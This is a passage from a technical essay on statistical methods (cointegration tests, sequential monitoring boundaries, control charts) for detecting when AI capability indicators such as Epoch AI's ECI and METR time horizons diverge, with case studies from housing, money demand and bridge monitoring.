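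More frequent data would barely improve the test. Moving from quarterly to monthly figures triples the number of observations, but a gap that closes by 40% a quarter closes by only 16% a month, so the product of the two rises only from 10 to 12. A better test requires data covering more years.

The choice of test can add some power. Ericsson and MacKinnon point out that the Engle-Granger test forces the immediate response of one series to equal its long-run response. This fits compute and capability poorly, because new chips improve scores only after someone has trained a model on them. A test based directly on the error correction equation estimates the immediate response separately, but it assumes that only the series on the left-hand side adjusts to the gap. If revenue from better models pays for more compute, both series adjust and the usual critical values no longer hold.

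Failing to find cointegration in a short AI series is therefore nearly uninformative. A positive result from a two-series test with the right limits would be more informative if not for another problem, which I think is more serious than low power.

### Exponential trends need no link

The tests assume that each series has a unit root. AI indicators may instead follow fixed exponential trends with temporary noise around them. In that case, the tests can falsely find cointegration between unrelated series.

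Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year, so that its natural logarithm rises by 1.61, and that the ECI rises by 15 points a year, close to its recent pace. With t in years and temporary deviations u and v,

ECI = c + 15t + u

log compute = d + 1.61t + v

Since 15/1.61 = 9.32, subtracting 9.32 times the second line from the first gives

ECI − 9.32 × log compute = (c − 9.32d) + u − 9.32v

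The trend is gone, and the remainder is stationary whenever u and v are. This would be true even if compute had no effect on capability. Using the calendar year in place of compute gives the same result, because ECI − 15 × year has no trend either.

Engle and Granger define cointegration for series without a fixed trend, and say only that series with trends would need proportional ones. But any two straight-line trends are proportional, so an analyst who is free to choose the weight can always make them cancel. The cancellation is evidence of a long-run relation only if theory fixes the weight beforehand, as it does for compute, spending and chip performance per dollar.

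This error becomes more likely as the sample grows, because the combination is stationary and the Engle-Granger test becomes certain to reject the hypothesis of no cointegration. Adding a time trend to the regression doesn't help. It corrects the limits for random walks that grow on average, but when the series vary around a fixed trend, it absorbs the growth and leaves a residual that is still stationary. The procedure's only protection is step 1, where the analyst should find that the series have no unit roots and stop.

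### Telling a shared trend from a link

Step 1 offers weak protection in a short sample. With 25 observations of a series that may have a trend, the Dickey-Fuller test rejects a unit root only if the t-statistic is −3.60 or lower. Many series with fixed trends will not meet that threshold, so the analyst will treat them as having unit roots and go on to step 2.

It helps to add a test that starts from the opposite assumption. *Monitoring stationarity and cointegration* (Wagner and Wied, 2014) builds on two such tests. The KPSS test assumes that a series is stationary, around a trend if necessary, and Shin's test assumes the same of the residual of a relation between series. Both add up the residuals from the beginning of the sample and check how far the running sum moves from zero. The residuals of a stationary series keep cancelling out, so the sum stays fairly close to zero. If there is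 a unit root, deviations persist and the sum moves much further away.

If the Dickey-Fuller test rejects a unit root and the KPSS test does not reject stationarity, the series probably has a fixed trend. The reverse outcome suggests a unit root. With 15 or 25 quarters, the most likely outcome is that neither test rejects, which means there is too little data to distinguish the two cases. Similarly, a failure to reject in Shin's test is not good evidence of cointegration, because short samples easily produce that result.

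The way a gap closes also gives more direct evidence of whether the two series are cointegrated or merely have parallel trends. Suppose a burst of construction lifts compute to twice its trend value. Its logarithm is then 0.69 too high, and the ECI is 6.5 points too low relative to it. If the series are cointegrated and the ECI adjusts, compute stays above its old trend line and the ECI climbs towards a level 6.5 points above its own old line. If they merely have parallel trends, compute falls back to its line and the ECI stays on its own. The gap closes in both cases, so a test on the gap alone cannot distinguish them.

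The analyst can test for this by regressing the change in the ECI on the previous deviations of both series from their own trend lines. The coefficient on compute's deviation should be zero if the trends are fixed and the series are not linked, and positive if capability follows compute. Swapping the two series tests whether compute follows capability. If unit roots are possible, the analyst has to use simulation to set the limit for these coefficients. Granger and Newbold's advice to estimate models in both levels and changes also helps here, because a shared fixed trend adds only a constant to the changes.

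Two series with fixed trends can still be related through their short-run deviations from those trends, and the correlation tests in the previous section are the right way to check for this. With 15 quarters of data and the trends removed, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level, even if successive deviations are independent.

A change in one series' growth rate is probably the best natural experiment. If capability follows compute, a lasting change in compute's growth should show up in the ECI, and the ECI should not change pace unless compute does. On Epoch AI's figures, the ECI sped up in April 2024, while the dashboard gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020. If that rate is accurate, no fixed weight on compute can cancel the ECI's trend both before and after April 2024. This counts against a simple stable relation between the two, though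 a single fitted rate can also hide a change in compute's growth.

### What the residual tells a monitor

An analyst who cannot settle which case applies can still follow the residual, but the same alarm has a different meaning in each.

| Behaviour of the two series | After a lasting shock to one | What a lasting gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unit roots and a link | The other follows and the gap closes | The relation has changed |
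| Fixed trends, no link | Shocks do not last, so the gap closes | One of the trends has changed |
| Unit roots, no link | The gap stays open | Nothing, since large gaps arise by chance |

If growth in training compute slows from fivefold to fourfold a year, the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1.39 a year instead of 1.61. If capability follows compute with a weight of 9.32, the ECI eventually slows from 15 points a year to about 12.9, and the residual settles close to its old level. The monitor may then never raise an alarm, even though AI progress has slowed by a seventh. If the trends are unconnected, the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, and the residual grows by about 2.1 points a year until it crosses the limit. A chart of the residual therefore detects divergence in both cases, but the absence of an alarm means that the indicators are on their old trends only if the trends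 are separate. An analyst who also wants to detect a joint slowdown has to chart each series separately.

If the indicators have unit roots but are not cointegrated, the residual is a random walk that will eventually cross any fixed limit, so it is useless for detecting divergence. The analyst should monitor changes in the indicators instead.

Even when indicators are truly cointegrated, monitoring them requires some allowance for error in β. Log compute rises so steeply that an error of 0.5 in its weight adds a false drift of 0.8 points a year to the residual. Engle and Granger cite simulations by James Stock in which the bias of such estimates can matter in small samples. The bias shrinks quickly as data accumulate, but over a few years an analyst could easily mistake the drift it causes for a slow divergence.

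### Relations that changed once

All of these tests assume that any long-run relation held for the whole calibration period. If the relation shifted partway through, the residual contains a step, which looks like a shock that never fades. *Tests for Cointegration in Models with Regime and Trend Shifts* (Gregory and Hansen, 1996) reports that the rejection rate of the augmented Dickey-Fuller test then falls dramatically. An analyst may conclude that two indicators were never related, when they had one stable relation before the shift and another after it.

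Gregory and Hansen's test allows for one break at an unknown date:

1. Pick a candidate date, leaving out the first and last 15% of the sample.
2. Fit the relation with one intercept, trend and weight before that date and another set after it.
3. Calculate the Dickey-Fuller statistic for the residuals.
4. Repeat for every candidate date and keep the most negative statistic.

Searching over break dates makes it much more likely that a residual will look stationary by chance, so the critical value is far stricter. For two series in long samples, it is −5.50 at the 5% level, compared with −3.78 for the Engle-Granger test with a trend and no break. With a standard error of 0.12, the adjustment coefficient would have to be −0.66 to reach the critical value of −5.50.

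The smallest sample in Gregory and Hansen's simulations has 50 observations. With 25, the earliest candidate date leaves three observations to estimate three parameters, so the line fits them with zero residuals. A version of the test that lets only the intercept change would need less data, but it would miss a change in the weight.

Gregory and Hansen warn that a rejection does not prove a break. The null hypothesis is no cointegration, so a relation that never changed can also lead to a rejection. They recommend a further test by Hansen, in which the null hypothesis is a stable cointegrating relation and the alternative is that the relation changes. The objection about fixed trends applies here too, because two unconnected trends, one of which bends once, will also give a stationary residual when the analyst fits each side of the bend separately.

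The test is also better suited to cleaning up a calibration period than to detecting a new divergence. It cannot date a break to the last 15% of the sample, which in a 50-quarter series is the most recent seven or eight quarters, the ones that matter most to someone tracking AI.

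## Monitoring a fitted relation as new data arrive

An analyst can look for a new divergence by fitting the relation once and checking each new observation against it. If the analyst repeats an ordinary 5% test whenever new data arrive, the overall risk of a false alarm is much higher than 5%.

If nothing has changed and the residuals are independent, testing only the newest residual each month gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm within ten months and a 92% chance within 50. Testing the average of all residuals since monitoring began lowers these chances to 19% and 32%, because successive averages share most of their data. With either test, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually if monitoring continues forever.

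### A boundary that widens over time

A control chart will eventually give a false alarm, and its designer sets the average number of observations before that happens, called the average run length. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, instead capped the probability of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. In their method, the analyst estimates the relation on a calibration period only, adds up the later residuals and compares the sum with a boundary that widens as more residuals are added.

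Trapani and Whitehouse (2020), in *Sequential monitoring for cointegrating regressions*, give a standard form of this boundary. With m calibration observations, k new ones and residuals measured in standard deviations, it is

c × √m × (1 + k/m)

The simplest case, estimating only a mean, shows why the boundary has to widen. The sum of k residuals has a variance of k + k²/m, where k comes from ordinary noise and k²/m comes from the error in the estimated mean, which enters every residual. With c = 2.24, the chance that the sum ever crosses the boundary is about 5%, however long monitoring lasts.

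This boundary is very high at the start, when the sum has had little time to move far from zero. A common refinement multiplies the boundary by (k/(m + k))^η, where η lies between 0 and ½. A larger η lowers the early part of the boundary, but c must rise a little to compensate, to about 2.8 for η = 0.45. The table shows how large the sum must be to raise an alarm with 25 calibration observations.

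| New observations | One ordinary 5% test | Boundary, η = 0 | Boundary, η = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 20.2 | 17.5 |

If the mean shifts by one standard deviation as soon as monitoring begins, and there is no scatter, the sum crosses the boundary at observation 21 with η = 0 and at observation 14 with η = 0.45. In quarterly data, those delays are more than five years and three and a half years. If the shift is two standard deviations, the sum crosses after eight observations with η = 0 and after three with η = 0.45.

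Later changes take longer to detect. If the same one-sigma shift comes after 25 quiet observations, detection takes 41 more observations with η = 0 and about 50 with η = 0.45, so the larger η helps only with early changes. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would take nine observations whether the shift came early or late, because its statistic cannot fall below zero during the quiet period. However, it does not cap the total risk of a false alarm. Chu and colleagues admitted that the shape of a boundary is "often dictated by mathematical convenience rather than optimality".

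### From a shifted mean to a broken relation

The plain sum works well when the residuals shift to a new mean. A cointegrating relation can also fail because its residual starts to drift like a random walk, with no particular direction. Wagner and Wied adapted the idea to detect this as well, by squaring the running sum:

1. Fit the relation on the calibration period and keep its coefficients fixed from then on.
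2. Calculate the residual for each observation and keep a running sum from the start of the sample.
3. Square the running sum at each date, and add up the squares separately for the calibration and monitoring periods.
4. Subtract the calibration total from the monitoring total and scale the difference by the variance of the residuals, with an allowance for autocorrelation.
5. Divide by a weight that grows over time, and raise an alarm when the result exceeds a simulated critical value.

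Suppose four calibration residuals are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Their running sums are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the squares of those sums add up to 2. If the next four residuals are all 1, the running sums are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their squares add up to 30, compared with 2 if the old pattern had continued. Squaring the running sums makes residuals that stay on one side of zero stand out, but only after they have done so for a while.

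The weight in step 5 serves as the widening boundary. It is the cube of the elapsed share of the sample if the relation has only an intercept, and the fifth power if it also has a time trend. Shocks to one indicator usually affect the others too, which biases ordinary least squares and would make the simulated critical values wrong. Step 1 therefore needs an estimator that corrects for this bias, such as those Wagner and Wied use. A free package on CRAN, the main repository for the statistical language R, runs the whole procedure.

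The same alarm goes off whether the series are no longer cointegrated or the relation's weights, intercept or trend have changed. For example, if the true weight on log compute changes from β to β + 0.5, the residual gains a term equal to 0.5 times log compute. That term has a unit root whenever log compute does, so a changed weight looks the same as a loss of cointegration.

The analyst must also decide in advance when monitoring will end. *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions* (Knorre, Wagner and Grupe, 2020) explains that a longer planned period raises the critical values, and advises keeping the period as short as possible. An analyst with 15 quarters of calibration data who plans to monitor for five years uses 43% of the sample for calibration. Planning for ten years reduces this share to 27% and makes an alarm less likely in the first five years.

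### How often the procedures work

Wagner and Wied simulated a relation with an intercept, a trend and two explanatory series, and turned its residual into a random walk immediately after the calibration period. The next table shows how often the version with the fewest false alarms detected the change before the sample ended. For these figures, they adjusted the critical values to give exactly 5% false alarms, which is not possible with real data.

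| Share of the residual that carries over before the change | 50 calibration observations of 200 | 100 of 200 | 125 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 80% | 89% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 71% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 53% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 9% | 10% | 32% |

In the lower rows, the shocks to the explanatory series also affect the residual more strongly, which makes estimation harder. With a carry-over of 0.9 and 50 calibration observations, the procedure detects a real break barely more often than it raises a false alarm, because a residual that keeps 90% of each shock already looks much like a random walk and a break changes it little.

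The timing of the change matters as much. With 50 calibration observations out of 200 and no carry-over, the detection rate falls from 51% to 17% if the change comes halfway through the sample, and to 6% if it comes three-quarters of the way through. Even the smallest of these samples would take 50 years to collect from quarterly data.

Trapani and Whitehouse add up squared residuals instead of squared running sums. This total grows roughly in proportion to time while the relation holds, and roughly with the square of time after a break. They compare the total with a function that grows at a rate between the two. They then use computer-generated random numbers to convert the comparison into a series with a known distribution, and apply a CUSUM to that series to raise the alarm. Because the method uses random draws, two analysts with the same data could in principle get slightly different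 alarm dates.

In Trapani and Whitehouse's simulations, with 50 calibration observations out of 100 and independent residuals, their procedure kept false alarms below 5%, while Wagner and Wied's gave between 5.2% and 8%. When the residuals had a carry-over of 0.9, Wagner and Wied's gave far too many false alarms. With only 25 calibration observations out of 100, both procedures exceeded 5%, Trapani and Whitehouse's by more. No AI series in the earlier table has even 25 quarters of data, so neither procedure's stated false-alarm rate would be reliable for those series.

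Both procedures can detect a change of slope or a loss of cointegration, but they generally take longer to detect the latter. Trapani and Whitehouse's procedure detected a change of slope sooner than Wagner and Wied's in every setting. In the best case, its average delay was 2.7 observations, but that required 200 calibration observations and a slope that doubled. A relation between AI indicators could change in important ways without its slope doubling.

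Knorre and colleagues tried to shorten the delay by adding up only the latest tenth of the sample, so that a long period without a break does not dilute a recent one. They also divided by the total from the calibration period, which avoids a separate estimate of the residual variance and reduces false alarms. With 500 observations, half of them for calibration, the shorter window raised the detection rate for a break three-quarters of the way through the sample from 28% to 34%. With 200 observations, 50 of them for calibration, the same design detected even an immediate break only 10% of the time.

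### The US housing market

House prices are a good test of these methods because economists later agreed that something had gone wrong in the housing market. Two relations should tie US house prices to fundamentals. The price-to-rent relation links prices to rents and the cost of owning a home, and the inverted demand relation links them to incomes, the housing stock and the same ownership cost.

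Anundsen (2015), in *Econometric regime shifts and the US subprime bubble*, repeated Johansen's test on a growing sample, adding four quarters at a time, to find when the evidence of cointegration disappeared. Wagner and Wied (2017), in *Consistent Monitoring of Cointegrating Relationships*, and Trapani and Whitehouse later applied their sequential procedures to the same data, calibrating on the 80 quarters from 1976 to 1995 and monitoring from 1996 to 2010.

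| Method | Price-to-rent relation | Inverted demand relation |
|---|---|---|
| Anundsen, repeated Johansen tests | 2002 Q4 | 2001 Q4 |
| Wagner and Wied, main version | 2006 Q4 | 2004 Q2 |
| Trapani and Whitehouse | 2005 Q3 | 2004 Q1 |

Another version of Wagner and Wied's procedure dated the break in the inverted demand relation to the second quarter of 2003. US house prices began to fall in 2007, so the warnings came between a few months and about four years ahead.

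The repeated tests gave the earliest dates partly because they did not control the overall rate of false alarms. If Anundsen's dates are right, the sequential procedures took between six quarters and four years to detect the change, even with 20 years of calibration data. All three studies were also done after the crash. An analyst in 2004 would have had to choose the relation, the calibration period and the end date without knowing that a crash was coming, using data that statisticians might later revise.

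Wagner and Wied's earlier application to credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, is less convincing. They monitored daily prices of swaps on the government debt of Austria, Cyprus, France and Germany at five maturities. The procedure raised an alarm for all 20 series between April 2010 and February 2011, before prices rose sharply in the summer of 2011. But there were no stable series for comparison, so the result cannot show whether the procedure would also raise alarms when prices are stable. The series also move together, so the 20 alarms are not independent confirmations.

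Knorre and colleagues used a calibration period closer in length to an AI series. They related emissions to income per person in 12 industrial countries, calibrating on 28 annual observations (1946 to 1973) and monitoring the next 43. For both carbon dioxide and sulfur dioxide, they detected breaks in nine of the 12 countries, some quite late. In the remaining cases, the relation fitted before 1974 still described emissions well through 2016, which is some reassurance that the alarms were not arbitrary.

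A break in such data may appear only because the analyst fitted a straight line to a curve. Emissions rose roughly in line with income until the 1970s and then levelled off in many countries. Knorre and colleagues note that a more flexible curve can remove the need for a break. A benchmark score that flattens as it nears 100% would pose the same problem if the calibration data covered only the steep part.

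### Several relations, or very few new observations

A panel may contain two long-run relations, such as one between compute and spending and one between capability and compute. A monitor that follows only the residual of the first would not detect a failure of the second if the first still held.

Sögner and Wagner (2019), in *Monitoring Structural Breaks of the Cointegration Rank in Error Correction Models*, instead monitor Johansen's model of the whole panel. Their procedures detect changes in the number of cointegrating relations, as well as model changes that leave that number the same. These are the right changes to look for in a panel, but the procedures require a reliable initial count of the relations. An uncorrected Johansen test often finds too many in a short sample, so the monitor might signal the loss of relations that never existed.

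Andrews and Kim (2006), in *Tests for Cointegration Breakdown over a Short Time Period*, deal with the opposite shortage, in which only a few observations follow a suspected break. Their approach is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Take the residuals after the suspected break, say three of them, and calculate a measure of their size, such as the sum of squares.
2. Calculate the same measure for every run of three successive residuals in the calibration period.
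3. Find the share of these earlier values that are at least as large as the new one. A very small share is evidence of a break.

This approach doesn't assume that the residuals are normally distributed, and it allows for autocorrelation because each run keeps its observations in order. However, fitting the coefficients to the calibration data makes the earlier residuals too small. Andrews and Kim reduce this bias by leaving out some of each run's observations when they estimate that run's coefficients.

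The test needs few observations after the break but many before it. Fifteen calibration quarters contain only 13 runs of three consecutive quarters, so even a new run more extreme than all of them would occur by chance about one time in 14, or 7%. Reaching 5% requires 19 runs, or 21 quarters, and overlapping runs carry less information than the same number of independent ones. In the dispute over OpenAI's task lengths, the readings before June contain at most one run as long as the disputed period, so the test cannot be done.

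Andrews and Kim's test is also meant to be used once, at a date chosen beforehand. An analyst who ran it every quarter would raise the chance of a false alarm, as with any repeated test.

### Control charts of cointegration residuals

Engineers have combined the two methods by using cointegration to find a stationary combination of drifting measurements and then plotting it on a control chart. Chen, Kruger and Leung (2009) proposed this for industrial processes in *Cointegration Testing Method for Monitoring Nonstationary Processes*. Temperatures, flows and pressures in a plant may drift for harmless reasons, such as a change in raw materials, so fixed limits on each of them would give constant alarms. The analyst instead fits Johansen's model to data from normal operation and monitors the residuals of the estimated relations. If there are several relations, their residuals can be combined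 in a T-squared chart.

*Cointegration: A Novel Approach for the Removal of Environmental Trends in Structural Health Monitoring Data* (Cross, Worden and Chen, 2011) uses cointegration to monitor structures such as bridges. A bridge vibrates at several natural frequencies, and damage usually lowers some of them. Warm weather can also lower them, often by more than damage does.

Suppose each extra degree of temperature lowers frequency A by 0.02 hertz and frequency B by 0.03. Over a year in which the temperature varies by 30 degrees, B moves by 0.9 hertz, but the effects of temperature cancel in the combination B − 1.5A. If the standard deviation of this combination is 0.02 hertz, damage that lowers B alone by 0.1 hertz shifts the combination by five standard deviations. A chart with three-standard-deviation limits then has a 98% chance of raising an alarm at the next reading, although B itself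 is well within its usual range.

With independent hourly readings, the same limits produce a false alarm about every 15 days. Frequent readings make up for a crude alarm rule because an engineer can wait a few hours to see whether the signal persists.

A fitted relation can also break when nothing has gone wrong. On Switzerland's Z24 bridge, natural frequencies rose steeply when the temperature fell below freezing, because the asphalt on the deck stiffened. A relation fitted only to summer data would probably raise a false alarm at the first frost. The calibration period therefore has to cover the conditions expected during monitoring. For AI indicators, it has so far covered mostly a few years of rapid growth.

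### When to refit

An engineer would want to refit the relation after the first frost so that the chart stops raising alarms every winter. Recursive cointegration monitoring does this automatically by updating the relation as new readings arrive. This removes false alarms after harmless changes and gradually corrects errors in the original estimates, but it can also adjust the relation to fit a real divergence, so that the chart stops flagging it.

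The effect is easy to calculate if the analyst updates only the mean of the residual. Suppose each new observation moves the estimated mean a tenth of the way towards the latest value, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 monitors the residual after subtracting that mean. The table assumes no random scatter.

| Change in the gap | Alarm with a fixed mean | Alarm with an updated mean |
|---|---|---|
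| Jumps by 2 standard deviations | 3rd observation | 4th observation |
| Jumps by 1 standard deviation | 9th observation | Never |
| Widens by 0.05 standard deviations per observation | 23rd observation | Never |

After a jump of one standard deviation, the remaining deviation falls below the allowance of 0.5 before the CUSUM gets halfway to its limit. With the slow drift, the estimated mean follows the gap closely enough to keep the deviation at or below 0.5, even though the gap grows without bound. Continuous updating works for sudden failures in a plant, but it therefore fails for the slow divergence that matters most among AI indicators.

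Trapani and Whitehouse keep the coefficients fixed. They conjecture that fixed coefficients, being less affected by outliers, give fewer false alarms, while updating them should be more sensitive to breaks. By updating, they mean re-estimating on an expanding sample, where old observations keep their full weight. An estimate that discounts old data, like the one in the table, adjusts to a break much faster.

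A safer policy is to refit only after someone has investigated an alarm and found a harmless cause, such as a change in how a company counts its users. Analysts should keep monitoring the old relation alongside the new one, so that small, reasonable updates cannot add up to a large change unnoticed. If the cause affected only the level of the gap, re-estimating the intercept and keeping the old slope requires far fewer observations than a complete refit.

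Refitting too early can also mix data from before and after the break. In simulations by Knorre and colleagues with 200 observations, 100 of them used for calibration, the monitor detected 49% of breaks that came just after the calibration period but only 18% of those that came halfway through it. But waiting to collect 25 quarters of data from after the break would leave the analyst without a usable monitor for more than six years. For AI indicators, keeping the old relation and reporting how far the gap has moved is often more informative.

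### The missing money

An alarm can be correct that a fitted relation has failed without identifying the cause. In the early 1970s, economists thought they had a reliable equation for predicting how much money people and firms in the United States would hold, mainly as cash and checking deposits (M1), from income and interest rates. From 1974, actual holdings fell well short of its predictions. Stephen Goldfeld, whose own work had supported the equation, called his 1976 paper on the failure *The Case of the Missing Money*. In the early 1980s, people instead held more M1 than such equations predicted.

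The misses were too large and persistent to be noise, but economists disagreed about the cause. One explanation was that money itself had changed. High interest rates and inflation had encouraged firms to hold less idle cash, and banks and funds had offered new alternatives to ordinary deposits. Then, from 1981, banks across the country could offer interest-paying checking accounts, which drew savings into M1. On this view, the old relation had ended and economists should estimate a new one.

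Others argued that the equation had been incomplete. Baba, Hendry and Starr (1992), in *The Demand for M1 in the U.S.A., 1960–1988*, found a stable relation across both episodes once they included inflation, the riskiness of bonds and the returns on new kinds of accounts. Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Simple Estimator of Cointegrating Vectors in Higher Order Integrated Systems*, used data going back to 1900 and found a long-run relation that looked stable. They could not estimate it precisely from postwar data alone, so part of the apparent instability could have come from short samples.

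Anundsen's account of the housing market has the same structure. He attributes the breakdown to the rise in subprime lending, and he recovers the earlier relation when he controls for it. This supports his explanation, but an economist who searches long enough after a break can usually find some variable that repairs the equation. A stronger test is whether the repaired equation predicts data the economist had not seen.

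A central bank that aimed for a fixed growth rate of M1 could have made policy too loose when people needed less money than the equation predicted, and too tight when they needed more. The Federal Reserve stopped setting targets for M1 in 1987 because it could no longer rely on the relation, although the cause of the breakdown was still disputed.

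## Problems that AI data pose for these tests

Control charts and cointegration tests assume that past readings are not revised and that new readings use the same scale. AI indicators rarely meet these assumptions. The relation between the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon illustrates most of the resulting problems.

### The ECI against the time horizon

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the logarithm of a model's METR horizon from its capability score. They used about 60% of the models with METR horizons, picked at random, and kept the other 40% for checking. The R² was 0.85, so the line left 15% of the variance in log horizons unexplained.

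A line through two models illustrates the calculation. GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.8 and a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 has 150.0 and 214 minutes. The horizon doubles 5.9 times over 24.2 points, or once every 4.1 points. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 155.6 in one edition of the index, so the line predicts a horizon of 9.2 hours. METR measured 11 hours and 59 minutes, a residual of +0.38 doublings.

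That residual is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, about two doublings. GPT-5's estimate of 214 minutes also predates METR's correction of March 2026, while the figure for Opus 4.6 includes it. If the correction cut GPT-5's horizon by the full 20%, the residual would double to 0.77. The cut was probably smaller, because the mistake distorted the estimates for the weakest and strongest models most, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains.

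A line fitted through more models is steadier. The table uses the seven models with new horizons in METR's January list, all uncorrected. Their ECI scores come from Epoch AI's table of about September 2026.

| Model | ECI | Horizon, minutes | Residual, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 3.5 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 126.0 | 3.6 | +0.01 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 | −0.01 |
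| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 101 | +0.43 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 121 | −0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 320 | +0.30 |

The horizon now doubles every 3.9 points, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.31 doublings. Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 in the September table, so its predicted horizon is 10.6 hours and its residual is +0.18 doublings. Because the fit uses only seven models and involves some extrapolation, the 95% range for a new model at that score is 5.4 to 20.8 hours. Undoing a full 20% correction would raise Opus 4.6's horizon to about 15 hours, still well inside that range.

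So a chart of this residual would raise an alarm only if a model's horizon were about half or twice the prediction. That gap equals 3.8 ECI points, or a little over three months of progress. This would be respectable sensitivity if the relation were this tight, but it probably isn't. Aigazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon* reports that Epoch AI used the ECI to predict horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured about 4.0, 6.6 and 5.3 hours, respectively. The measured horizons differed from the predictions by −0.3, +0.9 and +1.0 doublings, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest prediction, had the shortest measured horizon.

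The residuals in the table also vary by developer. Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 lie above the line, while o3 and GPT-5 lie below it. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their capability scores implied, and METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks. A few Claude releases in a row could therefore make horizons appear to rise faster than general capability. Giving each developer its own intercept would fix this, but would require estimating three parameters and a variance from seven models.

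### A horizon depends on how the analyst calculates it

METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 under several reasonable alternatives. The last column compares each with the prediction of 10.6 hours.

| Treatment | 50% horizon | Residual, doublings |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 11 h 59 min | +0.18 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h | −0.24 |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −0.47 |
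| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −0.56 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | −0.99 |

Opus 4.6 is ahead of the relation in the first row and behind it in every other row, falling just outside the 95% range in the last. The calibration models would also move, but by less. METR found that horizons generally changed by only 5% to 10% on private tasks, and that task-length noise mattered little for models before Opus 4.5.

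The second row is the oddest, because crediting the model with more successes shortens its horizon. METR's curve puts the chance of success on very easy tasks so close to 100% that a few failures there make it shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at longer task lengths, where few tasks constrain it.

The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The same was true for shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the leading models passed through in 2025. Task lengths are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on five and estimated the rest. It thinks 80% of such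 estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's test cannot separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a plainly better model, because their intervals overlap. This somewhat overstates the problem. The intervals include the variation expected from drawing a completely new set of tasks, but both models attempted largely the same tasks, so they share much of the error. An analyst can account for this using METR's published data, by resampling the tasks, refitting every model on each resample, and recording how much the residual varies. The resulting interval would be narrower, but it would not show whether the tasks represent real work, and METR (2026) warns that many people already overstate the precision of the horizons.

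The 50% and 80% horizons call for similar caution. They moved together for years and then seemed to separate, and commenters on *METR Time Horizons* disagreed about whether this was a break in trend or noise in recent 50% estimates. Each model's two horizons come from one fitted curve, and the ratio between them depends only on the curve's slope. METR found that a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each. With a shared slope, the ratio is the same for every model, so the apparent divergence disappears.

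### Series of records

Most charts of AI capability show only models that set a record. Such a series cannot fall, so a slowdown appears as a longer gap between records rather than a low reading. Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol followed on 9 July with 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July with 161.6, both about two points below the trend line for records. Because neither set a record, a chart with one reading per record would omit both scores.

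An obvious fix is to chart the waiting times between records. If records arrived at random, 53 days apart on average, only 1% of waits would exceed eight months, so a chart with a 1% limit would raise an alarm only after eight months without a record. Including models that didn't set records gives more data points, but their residuals must be measured from a new trend line, because a line fitted only to record-setting models is too high for the rest.

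Record scores also overstate capability. Suppose three equally capable models are released together, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. With five models the excess is 1.7 points, so the frontier rises slightly as more developers compete, even if no model is any better. An analyst can avoid this by tracking each developer's best model separately, but this gives several short series instead of one longer one.

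### Irregular dates

A panel of indicators needs readings on common dates, but AI models are released at irregular intervals. The usual fix is to interpolate. For example, GPT-4 held the ECI record from March 2023 until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points. A straight line between the two scores adds three unmeasured quarterly values.

Interpolated values are too smooth. The midpoint between two independent readings has half their variance and a correlation of 0.71 with each. A covariance matrix estimated with midpoints as real data will therefore understate the variance, and the smoothness will look like a persistent shift in a CUSUM. Interpolation also uses later data, since the value for August 2023 depends on a score from February 2024. A backtest on interpolated data would therefore detect changes earlier than any monitor could in real time.

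Carrying the last reading forward avoids using future data, but it keeps the series constant between releases. In the ECI, the residual would fall by about one standard deviation a month until the next record. A better option is an EWMA that gives readings less weight as they age. If a reading loses 20% of its weight each month, it keeps 70% after seven weeks and 7% after a year. The control limits then depend on the pattern of gaps, so the analyst has to find them by simulation.

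The worked example matched ECI and horizon readings by model because this makes dates unnecessary. But matching leaves only models with both scores. In May 2026, METR still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. METR published a horizon for Opus 4.6 15 days after the model's release, and one for Gemini 3 Pro after 77 days. These waits add to any delay in the chart itself.

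### Scores that change after publication

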